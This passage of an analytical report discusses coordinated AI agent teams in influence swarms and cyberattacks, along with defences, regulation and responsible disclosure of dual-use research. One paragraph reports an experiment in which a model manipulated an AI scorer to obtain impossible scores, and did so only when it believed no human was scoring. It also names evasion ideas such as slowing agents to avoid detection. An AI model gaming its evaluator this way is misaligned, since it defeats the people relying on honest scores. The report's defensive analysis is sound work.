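| **Only 0.1% of groups are malicious** | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| **Malicious groups adapt, and the detector catches 50%** | 500 | 4,950 | 9% |
| **The detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless groups** | 900 | 495 | 65% |
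| **A second, independent detector must agree** | 810 | 248 | 77% |

Cutting false alarms helps much more than catching the last few malicious groups. If the detector caught all 1,000 malicious groups but still flagged 5% of the rest, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Adding a second detector helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, but often they won't be. For example, the campaigners who agree to post the same sentence on the same morning would set off both a detector of matching text and one of matching times.

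Those campaigners are likely to cause false alarms because they really are coordinating. If a platform removed flagged groups automatically, it might silence the campaigners just before the vote on their road. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots activity often comes in sudden bursts and is hard to distinguish from a malicious swarm. Swarms could also learn to imitate the statistical patterns of grassroots activity.

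Human review would prevent some of these mistakes. At half an hour per case, reviewing the 5,850 alarms would take one person about 2,900 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. Meanwhile, a platform could take milder steps, such as temporarily not recommending a group's posts to strangers. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting errors. Telling the account holder seems fair, but a public label could damage an innocent person's reputation, and a malicious operator could use the notices to learn what triggers the detector.

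### Proposed defences against influence swarms

Schroeder and colleagues aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to expose, though they don't expect to stop every one. They propose that platforms continuously monitor live traffic for unusual coordination, with public audits of how well the detectors work. The detectors would check whether accounts are authentic and independent, so no platform or government would have to decide whether the accounts' claims are true. Detectors can still be biased in which accounts they flag.

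Platforms may not want to do this, since fake accounts increase the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour legal requirements, but they warn that governments could enforce them selectively against platforms they dislike. As a compromise, they suggest barring non-compliant platforms from app stores and advertising markets. This would be a strong incentive to comply, but it could give the few companies that run those stores and markets a lot of power over public debate. Some politicians may also not want to restrict the tools, because they spread manipulative material themselves.

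Users could also turn on an "AI shield" that labels posts likely to come from a swarm and lets them hide those posts. The software could score posts on the user's device to protect privacy. Schroeder and colleagues propose collecting anonymous feedback from users as an early warning, but a swarm could send false reports against its opponents and approve its own propaganda.

Schroeder and colleagues call defensive agents perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals. These agents would be clearly labeled and would answer a confirmed manipulation campaign with accurate information. A government could also use them to drown out critics, so the researchers would allow them only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. They doubt that well-meaning swarms could outcompete malicious ones, because platforms often reward outrage and honest operators can't impersonate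 people or lie to them. If both sides produced huge numbers of posts, people's own posts could get lost among them.

Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity among the most promising ways to make manipulation harder. A trusted organisation could check that someone is a real person and issue a cryptographic credential that confirms this without revealing a name. A platform could then limit each person to a few accounts. But millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and dissidents may not trust any organisation that knows who they are. Criminals can also hijack verified accounts or pay their owners for access. Schroeder and colleagues suggest rechecking accounts periodically, which would help more against hijackers than against owners who willingly sell access.

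They also mention a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 a month, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $10,000 a month. That might deter a small-scale fraudster but not a government, and the fee would also exclude some honest users.

Other proposals aim to make manipulation less profitable. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that swarms promote, ignore fake engagement when they rank posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Governments could act against companies that sell fake followers or whole influence campaigns. These measures would hurt operators who want money or buy these services, but not a state that builds its own swarm for political reasons.

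Finally, Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would share evidence and publish verified reports. It could find a swarm whose accounts are spread over several platforms, where each platform sees only a small part of the swarm. The observatory would need data from the platforms to do this, which again raises the problem of privacy.

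The case for these measures rests mostly on reasoning about how swarms would behave, not on field trials. Warnings, bans and shared alerts have reduced harm in simulations, but language models played the users. Researchers also cannot test the defences against a large campaign by a fully autonomous swarm, because none has been confirmed.

### Ordinary security measures

Attackers who use agent teams still mostly get in through known weaknesses. Tools such as ARTEX and Cairn let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try a greater variety of routes, but they don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target, according to an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) (*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, 30 November 2026).

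CISA therefore recommends familiar measures. Organisations should remove systems from the public internet where possible, install security updates promptly and use login methods that resist phishing. They should give each account only the permissions it needs, and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. These measures work whether the attacker is a person, one agent or a team. For example, replacing the 2022 login keys would have closed the route that Vapor Panda used into a Greek government body, however well the attacker's agents worked together.

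Agents also make basic security more important. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026), argues that skilled human attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so an obscure organisation faced little more than routine automated scans. In his view, agents are cheap enough for attackers to use them to search such an organisation's old web pages, forgotten subdomains and custom software. He recommends "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what outsiders can reach to what people need for their work.

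Defenders may also respond too slowly. An alarm may arrive within seconds, but managers can take an hour to decide whether to shut down an important system. CISA advises organisations to choose in advance who may take such steps and to rehearse them. It also recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity. Zorz reports that current tools favour speed over stealth, which makes them relatively easy to notice.

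Monitoring for bursts of activity protects individual victims better than it limits the number of victims, because an attacker could respond by slowing the agents down. Vapor Panda's agents reportedly worked 37 times as fast as human operators. Slowing them to human speed would give defenders more time, but the attacker could target 37 organisations at once and still run as many commands in total, while each organisation would see only ordinary activity.

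Small organisations may struggle to follow this advice. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos, who thinks the government acted late. A worker at a small water utility who gets an alert at two in the morning may not know what can be disconnected without stopping the water supply. Thomas wants the government to fund shared monitoring around the clock and, when it sees the same attack at three companies, to warn a fourth quickly. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security urges organisations to hire security staff now, while Roy Katmor of Orchid Security argues that hiring alone can't counter automated attacks. Both have a commercial interest in the subject. Their advice is compatible, since even automated defences need people to supervise them.

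CISA's alert refers defenders to guidance that Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's security business, published on 30 October on how to secure systems against "machine-speed intrusions" that use ARTEX and similar tools. Such guidance is probably more useful than attempts to suppress the tools, since ARTEX kept spreading after its developer withdrew the code.

### Defenders' own agent teams

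Defenders can also use agents to work faster. Google says Mandiant's threat defence service is centred on AI and uses agents in almost every workflow. People still assess the effects of new kinds of attack and make the important decisions about how to respond. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so it isn't strong evidence of how well the agents work.

The NCSC has a more ambitious plan. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks. Each organisation would control its own agents, which would communicate securely with other organisations' agents.

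Coordination could be especially valuable for defense. When one hospital is attacked, coordinated defensive agents can warn every other hospital, while separate agents would each have to discover the attack on their own. The shared alerts in Ren and colleagues' fraud simulation worked the same way.

Defenders can't simply copy attackers' methods, though. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. An attacker whose agent crashes a server loses little and can try another target, but a defender whose agent wrongly disconnects one may stop a hospital from treating patients. Several departments will therefore want a say before an agent is allowed to disconnect servers.

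Attackers can also try to manipulate defensive agents. Hammond and colleagues trained a model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain prompts can manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When the model believed that another AI system would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and sometimes obtained a score of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when it believed that a person would score them. The models were small and are now old, but a defensive agent that reads an attacker's files faces the same kind of risk. A manipulated agent could also mislead other agents on its team if they trusted its reports, so the power to shut down important systems should depend on more than one agent's judgement.

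### Laws and official rules

Hacking and fraud are crimes however many agents an operator uses, but AI regulation often focuses on a single model and its developer. Hammond and colleagues cite the example of Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets out when a general-purpose model counts as posing a systemic risk, based partly on how much computing went into its training. Developers of such models have had extra duties since August 2025. A team of smaller models might be just as dangerous even if none of them meets Article 51's conditions.

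CISA's alert deals directly with tools that attackers use to run agents, but it is not legally binding. The same is true of Countershift, a six-step programme that the FBI's director promoted on 1 December 2026 to help organisations prepare for attacks and report them. The alert does point to a binding CISA rule, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies how to prioritise security updates for their own systems. The directive gives some protection against agent teams, but it does not regulate agents.

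Other official guidance is for lawful organisations that run agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the NCSC and its international partners, advises organisations to start small, use agents only for low-risk tasks and apply established security controls from the outset, according to New Business. DIGIT reports that the NCSC also recommends human oversight for riskier uses, with named people responsible for what the agents do. The NCSC warns organisations against relying only on instructions to the agents. Criminals will ignore this guidance, but following it could make it harder for an outsider to take over one of a company's agents and corrupt the others.

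Liability law may be hard to apply to groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues note that a court often needs to find that someone failed to take reasonable care, and there are few precedents for what developers and users should expect of agents. If agents with different operators cause harm together, the court must also divide responsibility. Joint and several liability could help because it lets a victim recover the full loss from any one responsible party. For an adversarial team, the operator's intent makes blame easier to assign, but the victim must first find the operator, who may be in another country.

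Rules can also target a group's effects without identifying its members. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply, regardless of who moved them. A payment service could delay transfers when an unusual number of customers suddenly send money to new accounts. This would slow harmful transfers whether they came from a coordinated team of agents, copies of an agent acting separately, or a human gang. But it would also delay honest customers, and a patient operator could stay below the limit.

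## Whether research on cooperation should be steered or held back

Researchers who worry that their work on cooperation could help criminals can stop doing it or choose more carefully which parts to do first. The second approach is an example of differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies early and delaying those that raise risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work in this field, teaches the idea in its course but says nobody yet has a clear answer on how it would apply to cooperative AI.

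### Differential technology development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first described differential technology development, mainly with advanced AI in mind. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned it into a principle for research funders and regulators. A later version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames it. Their model is climate policy, in which governments supported cleaner technologies as well as restricting dirty ones. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reports that the price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%, so early support can make a safer technology competitive.

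*Differential technology development: preprint on the concept* distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, like the locks that stop unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. A defensive technology reduces the danger without changing the risky technology, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. A substitute, such as solar panels in place of coal, does the same job with less risk.

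The approach works only if someone can predict which technologies will do harm and can influence when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg, one of the colleagues, also describes a case where prediction failed. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of it in their stealth bomber project. Coordination among AI agents is a general-purpose technology, and Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for such technologies because their effects are hard to predict and usually mixed.

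Delaying research is difficult too. Sandberg's review of past bans suggests that they can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but people could too easily copy code across borders. Software that coordinates agents is just as portable, and many companies want it. A ban would mostly stop researchers who obey the law, including those who work on safeguards.

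Delay also requires almost everyone to agree. Suppose *n* research groups discover the same risky method, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each group has an independent 10% chance of going ahead with risky work, the chance that at least one does is 10% for one group and 65% for ten. Sandberg calls this problem the unilateralist's curse and points out that it becomes an advantage for protective technology. If ten funders each have a 10% chance of supporting a useful detector, the chance that at least one will is also 65%. Advancing protective work is therefore more promising than delaying risky work, if researchers can tell which is which.

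### Which research is protective?

The table applies the idea to four kinds of research on groups of agents.

| Research | How it could protect people | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| **Detecting collusion** | Auditors and platforms find harmful teams | Attackers test their own teams against the detector |
| **Agents that refuse harmful joint tasks** | Operators can't hide a plan as easily by splitting it up | Agents also refuse legitimate security work |
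| **Commitment devices** | Parties that distrust each other can keep agreements | Criminals make credible threats or reliable deals |
| **General coordination skill** | Defenders respond faster | Every operator gets a better team |

Detecting collusion, the subject of *Colosseum* (2026), looks like the clearest example of defensive technology. But attackers can learn what to avoid from a published detector, and the simulated fraudsters in Ren and colleagues' study became harder to catch as they learned from bans. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing how well a detector works and sharing the details only with platforms.

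Teaching agents to refuse harmful joint tasks could make commercial models safer, though it would not stop operators who remove the refusals from an open-weight model. An agent compiling a list of board members, for example, would have to work out that its teammates plan to impersonate them. It would need to know more about the other agents' work and reason better about their aims, and those abilities would also make it a more capable member of a harmful team.

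Commitment devices are harder to classify, because those that need the signature of everyone affected are much safer than those that one party can set up alone. General coordination skill is the riskiest of the four, because it isn't tied to any protective purpose. Companies might keep some of its benefits by offering agents only a shared record that an auditor could read, if agents worked as well through it as they do through private messages. But nobody would have to use the record outside those companies' services.

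Measuring a dangerous skill can also have mixed effects. The Foundation gave Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University about 640,000 Swedish kronor to find practical ways to measure the capabilities AI systems use for coercion. Developers could use these measurements to decide which models need restrictions, but someone who wanted a more coercive model could also use them to check whether training was working.

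In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose a test that could settle some of these disputes. They want researchers to measure how work on a safety goal affects both that goal and models' general capabilities. They call gains in general capabilities from such work "capabilities externalities". Suppose two methods each raise the share of harmful joint tasks that agents refuse from 20% to 60%. If the first leaves the team's performance on ordinary work unchanged and the second raises it by 30%, only the first clearly improves the balance between safety and capability.

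The usual tests of a single model wouldn't be enough for research on cooperation. Researchers would also have to compare teams with copies of the same agent working separately, before and after applying a method, to see whether the method increased how much coordination improves performance. People could still disagree about whether a more capable team is a danger or a benefit, because that depends on who uses it.

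### The Cooperative AI Foundation's advice and funding

The Foundation advises researchers to consider the risks whenever they choose a research direction or decide whether to publish. Since they often can't reverse these decisions, it recommends erring on the side of caution and asking safety-minded peers about work that might increase risk.

Consulting others could help a lot. Suppose the ten groups in the earlier example shared their judgements and published only if at least six of them thought it was safe. If their errors were independent, they would publish by mistake in about 1 in 7,000 cases instead of 65 in 100. The real improvement would be smaller, because researchers in the same field tend to share blind spots and enthusiasm for the same ideas. Also consulting people outside the field would reduce this problem.

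The Cooperative AI Foundation also has a policy of funding "differential progress", which it defines as favoring skills that increase welfare in a wide range of situations over skills that are useful for manipulation or threats. Its *Research Grants 2025* explains that work on fully cooperative settings, where all agents have the same objective, is much less likely to score highly on impact, because the Foundation thinks the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives. This preference may also reduce misuse, since a criminal who runs a whole team of agents can give them all the same objective.

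In 2026, the Foundation announced a larger programme in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists eight criteria, including whether a project would improve people's ability to understand, evaluate or control the risks of multi-agent systems. None mentions that the results could help malicious operators, although individual funders may add their own conditions.

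The Foundation's course gives no example of research that anyone changed or withheld because of its advice. Such cases may exist, since outsiders rarely hear about unpublished papers. Public warnings are easier to find. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents and acknowledges support from the Foundation, warns that agents might cooperate at other people's expense. It recommends using the research "with caution". That recommendation may influence other researchers, but criminals have no reason to follow it.

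### Would companies develop the same skills anyway?

Research on cooperation does improve agents' skill at working together, which could enable misuse, but holding it back would reduce harm only if criminals couldn't get similar improvements elsewhere. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to build better teams of agents. Anthropic did not need academics to invent its research system, nor did OpenAI need them to invent its swarm of 10,000 agents. The attackers in Anthropic's 2025 case used a commercial programming tool, and the published accounts of that attack and of the ARTEX campaigns don't link the agents' teamwork to research on commitment or opponent shaping.

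Academic ideas sometimes reach attackers after a long delay. For example, Cairn's agents share a blackboard, a design that researchers developed for speech recognition in the 1970s. But few people would say that those researchers should have kept it secret.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models with greater general capabilities were much more successful at collaborating in malicious scenarios. Developers will keep improving their models for reasons other than cooperation, so criminals' teams of AI agents would probably improve even if all research on cooperation stopped.

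If companies would introduce a method six months later anyway, publishing it now gives criminals at most six extra months with it. Academics could probably delay general coordination skill only briefly by withholding their research. The delay could be longer for skills that companies have less reason to develop. For example, a firm that runs all its own agents doesn't need them to make credible threats against each other.

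The Foundation wants to fund research that wouldn't happen without its support, and it is unlikely to fund work aimed at commercially valuable results. That is a sensible way for a charity to spend its money, but it also means that any harmful uses of the research are less likely to have come about anyway. A funder of neglected work therefore has more reason to check for misuse than one that pays for what companies are already doing.

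### Does coordination help attackers more than defenders?

The other premise is that people outside the group are worse off when malicious operators get better at coordinating. This is clearly true if only the operators improve, but if their targets improve too, people outside the group could end up either better or worse off.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually make people better off overall. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, and they think these benefits will often outweigh the harm to outsiders. They also expect gains in cooperative skill to add up, but gains in coercive skill to cancel out when both sides make them, much as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched. Finally, they point to history, in which larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

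The hypothesis depends on the gains being widely shared. A fraudster with a better team of agents has an advantage over a pensioner who has none. Dafoe and colleagues note that their point about coercion applies best to acts that only transfer wealth. For destructive acts, they rely partly on deterrence and cite the restraint of leaders with nuclear weapons. Deterrence works badly when the victim can't identify the attacker, as is common in cyberattacks.

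In Ren and colleagues' fraud simulations, a private channel helped the fraudsters and shared alerts protected their potential victims, so coordination can help both sides. The tests of the channel and the alerts don't show which side gains more, because the fraudsters in them ran on different models and were not equally capable. Researchers could find out by giving both sides of one simulation the same improvement in coordination and checking whether total losses rise or fall.

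Attackers and defenders also face different problems. A single criminal can tell every agent what to do, but the companies that need to warn each other about attacks are often competitors. A bank that reports a break-in may lose customers, while other banks benefit from its warning. Research on cooperation between parties with conflicting interests could help, for example by letting banks compare suspicious payments without revealing their customers' names. Such research may therefore help defenders more than it helps a lone criminal. Research that only makes a team with a single goal work better is at least as useful to attackers as to defenders.

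Criminal allies have conflicting interests, as banks do, so a tool that lets banks trust each other might also let gangs share ransoms. But banks can use courts, auditors and public registers, and a tool that depends on these institutions would be of little use to a gang.

### The case for continuing

Hendrycks and Mazeika support research on cooperative AI mainly because they think that without cooperation, conflict would be more likely, and people and AI systems would be less able to act together against dangerous AIs. Agents could, for instance, keep records of which other agents have behaved reliably and refuse to help one that is trying to gain power. There is a little evidence that agents can restrain each other. In Vaid's experiments, for example, warnings from honest agents reduced cheating.

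In their rough ratings of research areas, Hendrycks and Mazeika consider cooperative AI highly important and highly neglected, but hard to make progress on. They also make it a condition that researchers limit side effects on general capabilities. Much of the work on making agent teams more productive would probably not meet this condition, but work on reputation systems or on resisting a malicious teammate might.

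These benefits depend on who obtains the skill first. A reputation system for agents protects few people until many organisations use it, while a criminal can benefit from a better team of agents immediately. If criminals have better teams for ten years before the protective uses arrive, the research might do more harm than good, even if its eventual effects are excellent.

One possible answer is that responsible groups should try to get ahead. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a similar argument from research teams that want to build powerful AI before less careful competitors do. They find it "highly dubious" that a team could reliably sustain a large lead, and they think more safety research might reduce the risk better even if it could. The argument is weaker still for research that anyone can read, since publishing a method gives it to everyone at once. If it matters who gets a method first,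 researchers need to consider how they publish as well as what they study.

### How to publish risky work

Researchers can release everything openly, release it in stages to a growing group of users, tell only the people who can defend against it, or withhold it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a US system in which someone who discovers a dangerous AI capability would report it privately to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare before the public found out. The proposal adapts a practice from software security, in which researchers privately report a flaw to the company that can fix it. It mentions Fang and colleagues' teams of hacking agents as a sign that such capabilities were already emerging.

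A simple model shows why advance notice matters. Suppose defenders need *D* months to protect themselves after they learn of a new method, and criminals need *A* months to make use of it after publication. If defenders hear about it *s* months before everyone else, people are exposed for

*D* − *A* − *s*

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. The table assumes that *D* is six and *A* is two.

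| Choice | Criminals ready | Defenders ready | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open release now** | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months |
| **Private disclosure now, publication in month 4** | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| **Staged release to security teams now, with a leak in month 1** | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| **Withholding, until another group publishes in month 12** | Month 14 | Month 18 | 4 months |
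| **Withholding, until criminals start using the method in month 12** | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |

Withholding a method postpones the danger but doesn't shorten the period of danger unless people use the extra time to improve their security. If criminals discover the method themselves, defenders may learn of it only from the attacks. A staged release can work as well as private disclosure, but it gets riskier as more people take part. If each early user has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of a leak is 18% with 20 users and 63% with 100.

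Open-source security tools are a good test of these options because defenders have real uses for them. A small company can use a free penetration-testing tool to find its own weaknesses before a criminal does. Hendrycks and Mazeika nevertheless recommend research on threat detectors rather than automated penetration testers, because attackers can easily repurpose the testers. ARTEX supports their concern. Attackers adopted it, and it kept spreading after its developer withdrew the code.

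Google published its advice on defending against such tools on 30 October, 13 days after Vapor Panda's campaign began. With a few months of private notice, defenders could have had that advice before the attacks. It might not have helped much, because the advice was mostly familiar measures, and at least one victim had apparently left stolen login keys in use since 2022. For an organisation that slow, *D* is measured in years, which is longer than any realistic head start.

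Private disclosure has other limits. Unlike some software flaws, a method that makes every team of agents 20% more effective has no specific fix. Some attackers work for governments, so a researcher can't assume that a government will use a report only for defence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that vague definitions could lead companies to report too much or too little. It also built partly on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

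Secrecy also has drawbacks. American law has long allowed the government to keep some patents secret for national security. Sandberg reports that this seems to have kept inventions out of public view but also reduced later work based on them, even after the government lifted the secrecy orders. Withholding a general method for coordinating agents would similarly hinder lawful users, and companies would probably develop something like it anyway.

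The case for withholding is much stronger for ready-to-use attack code. Other researchers can usually learn what they need without it. Researchers can report how often a team of agents broke into test systems, how much of its success came from coordination and which defences stopped it, while sharing the attack code only with people who protect such systems.
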